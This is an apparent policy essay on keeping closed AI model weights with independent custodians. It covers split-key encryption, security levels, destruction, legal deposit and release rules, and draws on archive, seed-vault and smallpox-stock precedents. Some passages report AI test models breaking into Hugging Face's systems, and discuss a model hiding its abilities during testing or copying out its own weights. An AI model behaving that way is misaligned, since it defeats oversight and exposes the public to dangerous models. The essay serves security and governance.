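A thief who steals a model's weights can change the model as well as use it. Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that anyone with the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour. The paper is about models that developers publish deliberately, but the same is true of stolen ones. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses its API, but it can't recall stolen weights or add a safeguard to them.

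Each additional custodian gives attackers another target, and a university archive is unlikely to have as many security specialists as a leading AI company. Repositories are already targets. In July 2026, according to OPAQUE (2026), AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

Current guidance shows how much protection a custodian might need. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for the middle level, which is meant to protect against organised cybercrime and insider threats. RAND expects that an organisation could introduce them within six to twelve months. That would be a large project for a library, and five custodians might each have to do it.

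Even level 3 isn't meant to stop the most capable governments. Level 5 is meant to do that, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets a target of 2028 or 2029 for it. The standard's first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to prepare. NIST, the American standards agency, is also still developing security controls for AI systems that cover model weights.

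In the split-key design, each custodian's archive holds only encrypted files and a single share of the key. The custodians could then concentrate the strictest controls at the test site where people open the model, which is much cheaper than protecting five places to the same standard. But if they all use the same test site, they depend on whoever runs it.

A stronger objection, from the mathematician Olle Häggström, is that some weights shouldn't survive at all. His *On model weight preservation* responds to Anthropic's promise to keep its old models. He accepts that the case for the promise is considerable. But he imagines people discovering, some time after release, that a Claude model is extremely dangerous, perhaps because it can help make biological weapons. Anthropic would then need to shut it down very quickly. If the company kept the weights, someone might steal them, or the model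 or a related AI might copy them out. Häggström thinks keeping them could be unacceptably reckless. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and that it shouldn't have made the promise if the case is plausible enough, as he believes it is.

Testing before release doesn't resolve his objection. He argues that a capable model may hide what it can do during tests, and points out that people have kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release. Custodians would probably receive a model before anyone knew how dangerous it was.

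Independent custody makes his problem worse in one respect. A developer with the only copy can destroy it the day it decides to. If five institutions in four countries have readable copies, the developer has to persuade all of them to delete theirs, and one refusal or forgotten backup would keep the model in existence. A stored model can't copy itself, because a file does nothing until someone runs it. But an AI system running elsewhere could break into an archive, just as a human thief could.

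*Model weight preservation*, an essay on the possible welfare of AI systems, calls Häggström's concern "fairly compelling". One reply is that an unbreakable promise might help people make deals with AI systems that don't share their goals, but the essay doubts that anyone would believe one. It considers a promise with stated safety exceptions more credible. A custody agreement could include such exceptions from the start.

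It makes little sense to treat every model alike, because the objection is strongest for new models with abilities that nothing freely available can match. It is much weaker for an old model that open-weight models have overtaken, since a criminal could download one of those instead. The developer's trade secrets might still be worth stealing, but their loss wouldn't be a catastrophe for anyone else.

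### Vaults, delays and destruction by quorum

A reader of Häggström's essay suggested keeping a dangerous model in a maximum-security facility with no network connection, letting researchers study it there for a limited period, and permanently deleting it on a set date. Offline storage stops an intruder from copying the file over the internet, but an employee could still walk out with a hard drive, and the researchers would still have to open the model to study it. Keeping the model offline slows down checks only slightly, because a custodian's complete vote on a 2 TB model takes up 64 kilobytes, which someone could carry out of the vault on a small memory device after inspection.

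Offline storage works well with a split key, because a stolen drive then contains only an encrypted file. The remaining danger is that three custodians act together to open the model. Somebody might bribe or threaten them, or they might sincerely believe that the public should have it.

The developer could also delay the deposit until a year after release, or until it retires the model, so that thieves would find only older models in the archives. The delay would also give people time to discover dangerous abilities. But the developer would be the only holder during that time, and could lose the model, delete it or go out of business. It could publish the hash of the manifest on launch day, which would let custodians recognise the right files later but wouldn't help them recover lost ones.

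The developer could instead deposit the encrypted file at launch and hand over the key shares a year later. The custodians could check and repair their copies from the start. If the developer collapsed within that year, the custodians would have five encrypted copies that nobody could open unless someone recovered the key from the developer's systems.

Splitting the key also makes a model easier to destroy. With a three-of-five key, three custodians can make all five encrypted copies unreadable by deleting their shares, which takes seconds. The other two can't prevent this if they object, because two shares aren't enough to open the model.

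Splitting the key also makes forgotten backups less dangerous. Suppose that all five custodians agree to destroy a model and that each has an independent 10% chance of overlooking a backup. If they had readable copies, the chance that at least one survived would be 41%. With a three-of-five key, at least three forgotten shares would have to survive, and the chance of that is 0.86%. This partly answers Häggström, since a single holder with a readable backup would have a 10% chance of overlooking it. But the custodians can't destroy the developer's own copy or one that has already leaked, and nobody can prove that they have deleted a share.

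Quick destruction also makes mistakes and sabotage easier. Three frightened custodians could permanently erase a harmless model, and so could an attacker who reached three shares and their backups. Requiring four shares to open the model would increase this risk, because deleting two would then be enough to destroy it. The custodians could agree that destruction needs four votes, but three would still be technically able to do it on their own. They could also seal the shares offline for thirty days before deleting them, which would leave time to reverse a mistake but might take too long in the emergency that Häggström describes.

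Custodians also need a way to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to destroy. None of them can open it alone, so they would depend on evidence from the developer or a government. A developer could exaggerate the danger to get rid of a model that was embarrassing or contained evidence against the developer. The custodians could ask outside specialists to test the model first, but opening it for the tests would risk a leak.

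## How have institutions fared as keepers of material for others?

No institution has a record of keeping secret AI models on other people's behalf, so the best evidence comes from institutions that keep other things. Six arrangements are close enough to be worth comparing:

- CLOCKSS, the journal archive whose twelve machines poll one another, shows readers nothing until a title disappears everywhere else.
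- The Digital Preservation Network (DPN) copied American universities' research data among several repositories. It began in 2012 and announced its closure in 2018.
- In software escrow, a commercial agent holds a program's source code, the text from which programmers build it. A customer receives the code if the program's maker stops supporting it.
- The Budapest Treaty of 1977 lets inventors deposit a microbe with one recognised collection when they apply for patents in several countries.
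- The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in Arctic Norway, stores duplicate seeds for genebanks, the collections that preserve crop varieties.
- Two laboratories hold the only authorised stocks of variola virus, which causes smallpox. They are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, near Novosibirsk in Russia.

| Arrangement | Who deposits | Who owns the material | Who checks it | Who can take it out | Who pays |
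|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCKSS | Publishers | The copyright holders | The archive's own machines, and an outside auditor | Anyone, after the board opens a title | Libraries and publishers |
| DPN | Member institutions | The depositors | The repositories with the copies | The depositor | Members |
| Software escrow | The software's maker | The maker | Nobody, unless a client buys a check | The customer, after an agreed event | The maker, the customer or both |
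| Budapest Treaty | Patent applicants | The depositor, who can't withdraw it | The collection | Patent offices and others with a right to a sample | Depositors and requesters, through fees |
| Svalbard | Genebanks | The depositing genebank | The genebank, by growing the seeds | The depositing genebank | Norway and the Crop Trust, a seed charity |
| Smallpox stores | Laboratories that gave up their stocks | Two governments hold it, but other countries claim a say | International inspectors and national regulators | Nobody, though approved researchers can use it on site | The two governments |

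An archive can stay open for decades without anyone finding out whether its contents still work. Its age is therefore less informative than how often people have taken material out, what state the material was in, and what went wrong.

### Incomplete deposits

Software escrow has the worst published figures. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that more than 76% of the deposits sent to the company for analysis were incomplete, which would have made it harder for a customer to rebuild and maintain the software. But Iron Mountain was selling the analysis, and clients may have sent it the deposits they already doubted. If they had sent one deposit in five (an invented figure), anywhere from 15% to 95% of all deposits could have been incomplete. Iron Mountain also advertised a figure of 80–90%, from unnamed studies. These numbers are reasonable evidence that incomplete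 deposits are common, but not of how common they are.

Sometimes the maker can't supply everything even if it wants to. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* gives the example of a word processor whose spell checker comes from another company. The maker may lack the checker's source code or the right to deposit it. Particle physicists had similar trouble when they tried to rerun a published network that needed a score from an unpublished one.

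EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* describes a $295 check that lists the name, size, type and hashes of each deposited file. This check wouldn't reveal the missing spell checker, because the list can be accurate even if half the program is missing. The hashes are also of two insecure types, MD5 and SHA-1. At the next level, an engineer reads the documentation, checks the source code, reviews the third-party components, and reports what seems to be missing.

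Source code keeps changing, so its owner has to keep depositing new versions, usually every quarter according to EscrowTech's *Software Escrow Definition & Types Of Escrow*. A finished model's weights don't change, so a deposited copy won't go out of date. But a developer can still leave out a tokenizer or a classifier, and the escrow figures are a good reason to make the restore test a condition of accepting a deposit.

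Escrow agents sometimes release code. Iron Mountain describes a publishing company that wanted to keep maintaining and selling an important product after its developer ran out of money, and obtained the source code. Counts of such releases are hard to find, as are reports of whether customers then managed to build the software.

### Testing that a deposit is alive

The Budapest system makes testing compulsory. An inventor who applies for a patent has to explain the invention, but a written description of a new microbe may not be enough for anyone else to obtain it, so the inventor deposits a sample. Under BELSPO's *Rule 6. Making the Original Deposit*, a page from the Belgian science policy office, the depositor must sign a statement that explains how to grow the microbe, store it and test whether it is alive, and must promise not to withdraw it. A further rule, listed by WIPO, the UN agency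 that administers the treaty, requires the collection to test the microbe's viability and issue statements of the results.

A model custodian similarly needs instructions from the depositor and a test by somebody else. The treaty also provides for failure. WIPO has procedures for moving microbes to a substitute collection and for making a new deposit, which requires another statement from the depositor and another viability test. Nobody seems to publish how many deposits die, so we can't say how well the tests work.

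A few surviving cells can regrow a whole microbial culture, but the surviving part of a model's weights file can't regenerate the rest unless someone added redundant data beforehand. On the other hand, a custodian can copy a file exactly, while a living culture may change as it grows. A viability test shows only that a culture is alive, so a healthy sample of the wrong microbe could pass, just as a weaker model could pass a restore test based on its own answers.

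Replacement deposits are less useful for AI custody. The inventor of a microbe usually still has it and wants to keep the patent, but a developer that has gone out of business can't send another copy of its model.

### Who decides when material comes out

If a publisher discontinues a title and nobody can get it from any other source, CLOCKSS's board can declare a "trigger event" and make the title free for everyone to read. In December 2017 it opened 21 journals that SAGE Publishing had acquired from a smaller company. Van Dyck (2018) explains in *The CLOCKSS Archive* that SAGE had decided to stop publishing them and providing access. CLOCKSS (2020) announced the release of 11 more journals after their publisher, Medknow, dropped them.

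CLOCKSS (2022) counted 66 released journals, containing 43,000 articles, among the more than 35,000 journal titles in its archive, or fewer than one in 500. On 22 August 2026, its *Title List* for a server in Edinburgh showed 83 released titles from 21 publishers, of which the server had collected 82. CLOCKSS has therefore repeatedly released material in a readable form, which is better evidence of its reliability than its age or its audit score, though CLOCKSS says that score is the highest its auditor, the Center for Research Libraries, has ever awarded. The release count doesn't measure how many titles disappeared from the web without the board releasing them.

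Even a routine release takes some searching. Under CLOCKSS's *Extracting Triggered Content*, staff query a database on one of the machines to find every part of the title, then search a separate machine for parts that haven't yet reached the archive. Searching would be easier for AI custodians because a manifest lists every file in a deposit.

The CLOCKSS condition would be much too broad for closed models. Taken literally, it would let the board publish every closed model on the day it is retired, because the public loses access then. An AI developer might lose valuable trade secrets that way, whereas SAGE had little to lose when CLOCKSS opened journals that the publisher had chosen to abandon.

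Publishers accept the rule partly because they help to apply it. The Center for Research Libraries notes that libraries and publishers have equal numbers of seats on the CLOCKSS board, currently twelve each. If decisions need a simple majority, the libraries can't open a title when all the publishers object, but no single publisher can keep its own title closed. This balance would be harder to strike for frontier models, which come from only a handful of developers. On a board of four developers and four custodians, each developer would have an eighth of the votes, and all four would probably share an interest in keeping models closed.

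Under the Budapest Treaty, set rules decide who can obtain samples of deposited microorganisms, rather than a board voting on each request. In *Access to microorganism deposits under the Budapest Treaty*, the New Zealand law firm AJ Park lists three situations in which the treaty allows access. A patent office is entitled to a sample if it declares that it has received a relevant patent application, and BELSPO's *Budapest Treaty Regulations* state that the collection "shall" then provide it. The depositor can also obtain a sample or authorise somebody else to, and other people can qualify under patent law.

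A custodian with no discretion can't give in to pressure from the depositor, but it also has to grant a request that seems dangerous if the request meets the formal conditions. This matters more for a model, because nobody can recall weights after a mistaken release.

### Members who paid and didn't deposit

The Digital Preservation Network (DPN) closed because it lost members, and its technology seems to have been sound. *The Demise Of The Digital Preservation Network* (DSHR's Blog, 2019) describes its original plan, in which different repositories would specialise in text, data or moving images, and the network would copy and audit the files and provide for succession if a repository failed. Independent custodians of AI models would do something similar for one another.

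At its largest, DPN had 62 members but deposits from only 27 institutions, according to the closing notice reproduced by Digital Scholarship. If all the depositors were members, 35 members were paying for a service they hadn't used. When membership fell to 31, the board decided it couldn't design changes that would keep the network going. Preservation Matters (2018), a blog about digital archives, calls DPN an elegant technical solution but reports that the service was never clear enough. Some members had trouble explaining what it added to ordinary storage.

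An AI developer could ask the same question, since it already backs up its models. Patent applicants, by contrast, use the Budapest system because they want patents. The collections charge fees, and according to the *Summary of the Budapest Treaty on the International Recognition of the Deposit* (2022), the treaty has no budget and its member states pay no contributions for belonging.

DPN's closure probably didn't destroy any data. According to an account on DSHR's Blog (2019), DPN was a broker, and the underlying repositories held the files. The board promised to consult each member about its content, and the Texas Digital Library's *The Digital Preservation Network (DPN) to Cease Operations* (2018) records a promise by DPN's partners to help depositors through the closure. A published list of what each depositor recovered would be stronger evidence than these promises. DPN was more open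 than most failed archives, though. Its staff released some of their lessons and discussed them with The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), a publishing blog.

A group of AI custodians could limit the damage from a similar collapse by ensuring that the custodians have every file and key its central office has. According to Knowledgespeak, four of CLOCKSS's twelve library sites, in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada, have agreed to keep the archive running if the whole organisation fails. CLOCKSS hasn't needed this plan, so nobody knows whether the four libraries would find the money.

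### The one large withdrawal from Svalbard

The Syrian war tested the Svalbard seed vault. ICARDA, an international centre for farming research in dry regions, kept its main seed collection near Aleppo. ICARDA says it sent 116,476 seed samples to Svalbard between 2008 and 2014, about 80% of the collection it held in trust in Syria. During the war it decided to move its seed collection work to Lebanon and Morocco and rebuild the collection there.

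ICARDA withdrew 38,073 of its seed samples from the Svalbard vault in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and the last 24,049 in 2019. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017) reports that the 2015 seeds arrived in good condition, that staff sowed them that November, and that ICARDA returned more than 20,000 fresh samples to the vault in 2017. By February 2022, ICARDA again had almost 100,000 samples in the vault, according to the Crop Trust.

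This is much better evidence than survival, because the seeds grew after the original site became unusable. But as of the 2019 withdrawal, ICARDA was the only genebank that had needed its seeds back, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*. By the end of 2022, 93 genebanks had deposited 1,195,244 samples, and we can't tell from ICARDA's experience how many of the others' seeds would grow.

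Recovery took about seven years and required land, staff and outside money. The Crop Trust had spent more than $75,000 on shipping by 2017, according to its *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault* (2017). Restoring a model would take days or weeks if suitable machines were available, but a custodian should still arrange in advance where the work will happen and who will pay.

ICARDA also had to reduce its backup to use it, because seeds sent out from Svalbard were no longer in the vault. It withdrew the collection in stages, so a disaster in Lebanon in 2016 would not have destroyed everything. Digital custodians avoid this problem because they can send out a copy and keep their own.

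The comparison is weakest on consent. Norway's agriculture ministry reported in *Svalbard Global Seed Vault returns seeds to Syrian Gene Bank* (2015) that ICARDA itself requested the first withdrawal of its seeds. Nobody objected, so Svalbard resembles a backup service for developers and tells us little about whether a custodian would hand a model to a court or researcher over the developer's objection. Crop seeds also wouldn't attract the criminals and governments that might try to steal a frontier model.

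### Inspecting a dangerous collection

The smallpox stores are a better guide to keeping something that could do great harm if it escaped. In 2021 the Russian store, VECTOR, had 120 strains of the virus and the American one, at CDC, had 360 distinct isolates, according to a World Health Organization report (WHO, 2022), so the Russian store can't be a complete backup of the American one. Research had used up about 70 other isolates at CDC, whereas running a model doesn't use up its weights.

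Under the rules set out in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), anyone using live smallpox virus needs WHO's permission and must work in one of the two laboratories that hold it. No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome. In 2021 CDC used live virus 28 times, 25 of them to develop antibody treatments. NDIF gives AI researchers access to large open models in much the same way. A custodian could give researchers access to a closed model on those terms long before anyone agreed to release it.

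WHO's member states require it to inspect both laboratories every two years. WHO (2018) describes a five-day visit to CDC in May 2017. Two inspectors entered the long-term store. Two people from VECTOR attended as observers but had to leave during the inspectors' private discussions and the presentation of results. The inspectors graded each problem by urgency and reviewed those left over from earlier visits. They found nothing that needed immediate correction, but trainers still weren't consistently signing staff training records. The inspectors also didn't receive a document they had requested about fumigating hospital rooms.

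AI custodians could copy much of this, especially publishing a list of unresolved problems and including observers from another holder, who have the expertise and motive to notice weaknesses. But the inspectors saw no live work with the virus because the laboratory was closed for maintenance, and WHO stated that CDC remained responsible for safe storage.

Inspections have also fallen far behind schedule. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists visits to VECTOR in February 2019 and October 2023, four years and eight months apart. WHO postponed inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, then postponed a visit to VECTOR again because inspectors weren't available. CDC went almost three years without a visit. A custody scheme that relied on international inspectors would need some checks that don't require travel, such as polls and storage proofs.

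Inspections have continued despite a serious political break. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO in early 2026, in February according to The Insider's *Pulling the plug* (2026). WHO's inspectors still visited CDC from 27 April to 1 May, but only because the American government let them in. WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing requiring immediate correction.

Two known mishaps are relevant to AI custody. In April 2021 one of CDC's long-term freezers failed. Staff moved the samples to another freezer, told WHO in writing, and had moved them back by 2 August. The second mishap was more worrying. In 2014 people found 16 old vials in another American facility, labelled as variola or suspected of containing it, and six contained live virus. The vials had been outside the authorised stores for decades, in a country that hosts one of those stores, and inspections of CDC and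 VECTOR did not cover them. A forgotten hard drive with a model's weights would be at least as easy to overlook.

### Thirty years of postponed destruction

In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, decided that the remaining smallpox stocks should be destroyed. They still exist.

| Year | What the Assembly did |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Repeated that the stocks should be destroyed, but allowed the laboratories to keep them until 2002 at the latest |
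| 2002 | Allowed them to keep the stocks for further research, with no new date |
| 2011 | Repeated that the stocks should be destroyed, and again postponed choosing a date |
| 2024 | Endorsed keeping the stocks, with a review in 2029 or sooner |

The delays had some scientific justification. American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox, in 2018 and a second drug in 2021. In 2018 most of WHO's expert committee on the virus thought drug research still required live virus, though most also thought new vaccine research did not. Several governments also wanted more research. When the Assembly postponed the decision in 2011, 27 countries supported the American case for delay, according to CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition*.

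But the reasons for keeping the virus have also broadened. In 2021 the committee noted that two drugs had been approved and that the research programme was meeting its objectives. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* now gives preparation for mpox, a related disease, as another reason for keeping the stocks. The two laboratories that hold the virus have permanent representatives on the committee. The People's Health Movement, which campaigns for destruction, argues in *Smallpox eradication* that the laboratories carry some risk and that inspectors keep finding things to improve.

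Destroying the variola stocks would also achieve less now than it once would have. Scientists reported in 2016 that they had made horsepox, a related virus, from scratch, and WHO has acknowledged that laboratories could now recreate variola from published information. AI is only partly comparable, because nobody can rebuild a particular set of weights from a paper about the model. But another developer may soon train a model with the same dangerous abilities, and deleting the old one wouldn't prevent that.

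The smallpox dispute makes it doubtful that AI custodians would obey a deadline for destroying a model. In 1999 the World Health Assembly set a firm three-year limit on keeping the virus, then lifted it before it expired. This may reassure people who want to preserve models, but it would not reassure Häggström. A custody agreement could at least bar the holders from voting on whether to extend a deadline.

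Verifying destruction is a separate obstacle. WHO has a procedure for witnessed destruction, and its staff and other observers watched the disposal of virus DNA from South Africa in 2014 and later of the vials found in the United States. But witnesses can confirm only that the material brought to them was destroyed. When the Assembly was due to discuss the stocks again in 2014, The Independent wrote that tensions over Ukraine would make Russia and the United States less likely to trust each other not to keep some virus secretly. AI custodians who destroyed their key shares would have the same reason to wonder whether the developer had kept a copy.

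## Who could require a deposit or order a release?

No law in force in late 2026 appears to require an AI developer to deposit a closed model's weights with anyone. A custody scheme would have to begin with a voluntary contract with the developer, a condition set by somebody whose money or computers the developer needs, or a new statute. Nobody seems to have tested rules for releasing a deposited model either, so any rules have to be inferred from how courts, libraries and escrow agents handle similar requests.

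### Contract, condition or statute

A contract is the quickest way to establish who can require a deposit or order a release. A developer could sign one with five universities without waiting for a legislature, and the parties could settle details such as who pays for the restore tests. But the developer can refuse any term, and can let the contract expire. People who didn't sign, such as a researcher who later needs the model, usually can't enforce the contract unless its terms give them that right. The parties should therefore name the groups that may ask for release, forbid the developer to withdraw a deposit, and allow it to sell the model only to a buyer that accepts the same terms.

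A government department or a cloud provider could get a reluctant developer to sign by insisting on custodians' receipts before using its model. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* describes an executive order of June 2026 under which American officials may vet advanced models for up to a month before release. Officials could ask for receipts at the same time, but the vetting is voluntary. Any such condition is only as strong as the developer's need for the other party. It may also lapse when the two stop doing business, unless the buyer insists that the deposit outlast the purchase.

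A statute could bind unwilling developers and cover models they use only internally, but in the United States it might be unconstitutional. American copyright law requires publishers to send copies of their books to the Library of Congress. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled that the government couldn't demand books from a small Virginia publisher without paying, because the government was taking the publisher's property and giving nothing in return. A developer could make the same argument about weights worth billions of dollars.

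An older Supreme Court case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), suggests a way round this. The court let the government use trade secrets that a pesticide maker had submitted for permission to sell its products, as long as the company had known the terms when it applied. Lawmakers could therefore defend a deposit requirement more easily if they attached it to a licence or a government contract.

### How far legal deposit goes

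Legal deposit is the obvious model for a statute, and it already supplies the British Library and five other libraries with publications. The libraries' *Joint Collecting Framework for Legal Deposit 2023-2030* describes a system that aims to collect everything published in the UK and Ireland. The libraries keep the material permanently, with copies at several sites. About half the books and journal titles they receive are now digital.

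Readers can consult most of the digital material only in library buildings, on terminals the libraries manage. Users of the UK Web Archive have told the libraries that the limits on remote access and data analysis harm research and push them towards foreign collections.

France once named AI in its legal deposit law. The 1992 text, which WIPO publishes in English, covers "software packages, data bases, expert systems and other artificial intelligence products". Anyone who published or imported such a product had to deposit it. Vayssade's *Les documents informatiques* reports that, while the government was preparing the law, a minister argued that society's memory required preserving some computer publications. Researchers could consult deposited products individually on the library's premises, subject to copyright and legally protected secrets. The fine for deliberately failing to deposit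 was at most 500,000 francs (about €76,000). More usefully, a court could set a deadline and add a fine for each day of delay.

The 1992 law wouldn't have covered ChatGPT or Claude, because it applied to AI products only if their makers distributed them on a physical medium such as a disk. Later wording refers simply to software and databases. French law also covers any message communicated to the public electronically, as the government pointed out in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no AC207* (2016). A chatbot's answers might fit that description, but its weights don't, because the public never receives them.

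It isn't even clear which legal category weights belong to. In *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, Sousa e Silva (2024) observes that an automated training process generates these models, so nobody writes them individually as programmers write classic software. He asks whether the weights might be protected as a database instead.

No country appears to apply legal deposit to the weights of closed models. A statute that did so would have to require deposit when a model is deployed, not when it is published. It would also have to deal with models whose weights never enter the country. CENL's *Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025), a collection of papers from European national libraries, lists servers outside national jurisdiction among the difficulties of digital deposit. A customer in Paris can use a model on a server in Virginia without anyone importing the weights into France. Lawmakers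 could instead require a deposit from companies that sell the service in France.

They would also have to decide which updates count as a new model. The 1992 law allowed a committee that included the affected professions to propose which documents the libraries should collect. A committee for AI might ask for a full deposit of each major release and only the hashes of minor updates.

### Documents, auditors and weights

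Current AI laws require developers to produce documents and, in some cases, to give officials access to a model. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must maintain technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. If the provider is based outside the EU, its representative there must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. The Commission can also evaluate the model and request access to it through an API or other technical means. The provider doesn't have to preserve the weights for ten years, so the documents could easily remain after the weights have been deleted.

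Three American states had laws on AI developers' safety frameworks by August 2026, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The third law appears to be Illinois's SB 315. ARI objects that such laws don't guarantee a developer's framework is adequate. None of the three appears to require developers to deposit model weights.

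Unlike a custodian, an auditor inspects the files without keeping a copy, so the developer could still delete the model afterward. But auditors could confirm that the deposited files match those the developer uses.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Later that month both companies and four others signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors. All these commitments are voluntary, and none appears to mention deposits.

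An evaluator who works inside the company would be well placed to check the serving machines against the manifest and certify the deposit. The certification would be worth little unless the evaluator had the right to announce a refusal to certify and the developer couldn't cut off the evaluator's pay. ARI says that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet, and proposes that government examiners do the work until one does. Those examiners could also certify deposits, though a custodian abroad might want a second opinion.

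A certifier would also need to know which models should have been deposited. The national register that McKernon and colleagues propose could help, because developers would have to confirm or update their entries twice a year. Developers could report the state of each deposit at the same time.

### Five requests for release

Release can mean giving somebody a copy of the weights or running the model for them under supervision. Nobody can recall a copy, so supervised use should be the default. Neither the developer nor the custodians should decide a disputed request alone, because the developer has an interest in refusing and the custodians may know little about the subject of the request, such as medicine or bankruptcy. The deposit agreement could name a small independent panel to decide, and the parties could appeal its decisions to a court. The custodians would use their key shares only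 as the panel or court directed.

| Situation | Who decides | Evidence needed | Copy or supervised use | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is insolvent | The insolvency court decides who owns the model, and the panel decides who may use it | Court filings, and proof that nobody is maintaining the model | A copy for the new owner, or supervised use if there isn't one | Its administrator asks the court to block the release |
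| The developer has deleted its copy | The panel | A signed statement from a company officer that gives the reason | A copy for the developer if the deletion was an accident | It shows that a court ordered the deletion, or that the model is dangerous |
| A hospital depends on a withdrawn model | One panel member within days, then the full panel | Records of clinical use, and the time needed to validate a substitute | Supervised use for a fixed period | It offers to continue the service, or shows that the model has a dangerous fault |
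| A researcher wants to repeat a study | A custodian's access committee | The published study, the exact model version and a test plan | Supervised use | It has 30 days to identify a secret or danger that the work would expose |
| A government has suspended the model | The government, subject to its courts | The text of the order, with its scope and end date | Neither, unless the order allows it | It challenges the order in court or negotiates with the agency |

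American bankruptcy courts often refuse to enforce a clause that takes effect only because a company has gone bankrupt, so a developer's insolvency may not work as a trigger for release. The parties could instead make release depend on the developer failing to do something, such as confirm within 60 days that somebody is still maintaining the model. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code protects those who already hold a licence to a bankrupt company's intellectual property. The custodians should therefore receive, on the day of the deposit, a limited licence to store and run the model, rather than a promise of one later.

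Creditors will want to sell the weights, and publishing them would destroy most of their value. The custodians should normally wait for the sale and give the buyer a copy if it needs one. If nobody buys the model, the custodians could keep it and offer supervised use.

Nobody else gains a right to the model when a developer deletes its copy. The custodians should first freeze the deposit, so that nobody can destroy the remaining copies until the panel knows what happened. If an engineer erased the files by accident, the custodians can return a copy after confirming the request in person. If the developer deleted them to save money or avoid embarrassment, the custodians can keep their copies on the usual terms. The panel would have to rely largely on the developer's account, because a missing storage proof is only a hint that the files are gone.

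The hospital has the most urgent claim. After the US government's June 2026 order made Anthropic suspend two models, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to check whether validation procedures or sector rules required a review before they switched models. A hospital might need months to complete such a review. Running the trillion-weight model in the earlier example for six months would cost about $420,000, and a custodian would have to find the machines. The developer already has suitable machines, so the panel should first ask whether the developer will continue the service for a fee.

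Even a fast panel would be too slow to help in the first few hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company shut off the models that day. A hospital therefore needs a fallback procedure even if custodians hold a copy. A custodian that ran the model could also face a claim if a wrong answer harmed a patient. Few libraries would take that risk without insurance and a written promise from the hospital or the state to cover claims.

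Researchers can usually repeat a study using only the model's answers. A day of supervised use would cost about as much as a restore test, which a research grant could cover. French law lets accredited researchers consult deposited material individually, on the holding institution's premises, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. Supervised remote use would be more convenient, and the complaints about the UK Web Archive are a good reason to offer it. The developer should be able to object that a test would reveal a secret or a dangerous ability, but not that the result might embarrass it.

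### Secrets, copyright and personal data

A model can remain a trade secret while custodians hold it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An encrypted deposit under a confidentiality agreement should meet that test, but publishing the weights would end the secrecy permanently. Libraries already deal with such limits. The French national library's *Guide juridique IA* (BnF, 2026) lists trade secrets, competition law and personality rights among the legal constraints on heritage data used with AI.

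Copyright is harder because courts disagree about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights didn't store the pictures used in training. That month a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the lyrics in the weights counted as copies. These were lower-court rulings about different models. If both approaches stand, a German custodian might infringe copyright by storing a file that a British one could lawfully keep.

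A deposit could also become evidence in copyright cases. The French Senate has passed a bill that would create a presumption that an AI provider had used a protected work if there were some indication that it had, according to the text sent to the Assemblée nationale. The provider could prove otherwise. An author might search an old model held by a custodian for memorised text, or the developer might use the model to rebut the claim. Developers who expect to lose such cases will be less willing to make deposits.

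The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask organisations to erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Nobody can reliably remove one person's data from a finished set of weights, and any change to the weights would also change the hash. The right to erasure has an exception where deletion would seriously impair archiving in the public interest. A national library with a statutory duty could probably rely on that exception more easily than a storage company could.

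Regulators can also order a company to delete an entire model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, over its use of customers' pictures for facial recognition. The company had to delete the data and the models it had built with those pictures. If five custodians had held copies, the models could have survived after Everalbum deleted its own files.

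The deposit agreement should therefore require the developer to tell the custodians about any deletion order. Custodians bound by the order would have to delete their copies or key shares, but one outside the regulator's jurisdiction could still refuse. Some orders might let custodians keep a sealed copy as evidence of what the company had done, though a person whose face was in the training data could reasonably object.

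### Custodians in several countries

The order that the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June 2026 gives some idea of what foreign custodians would face. The order, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the two models to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

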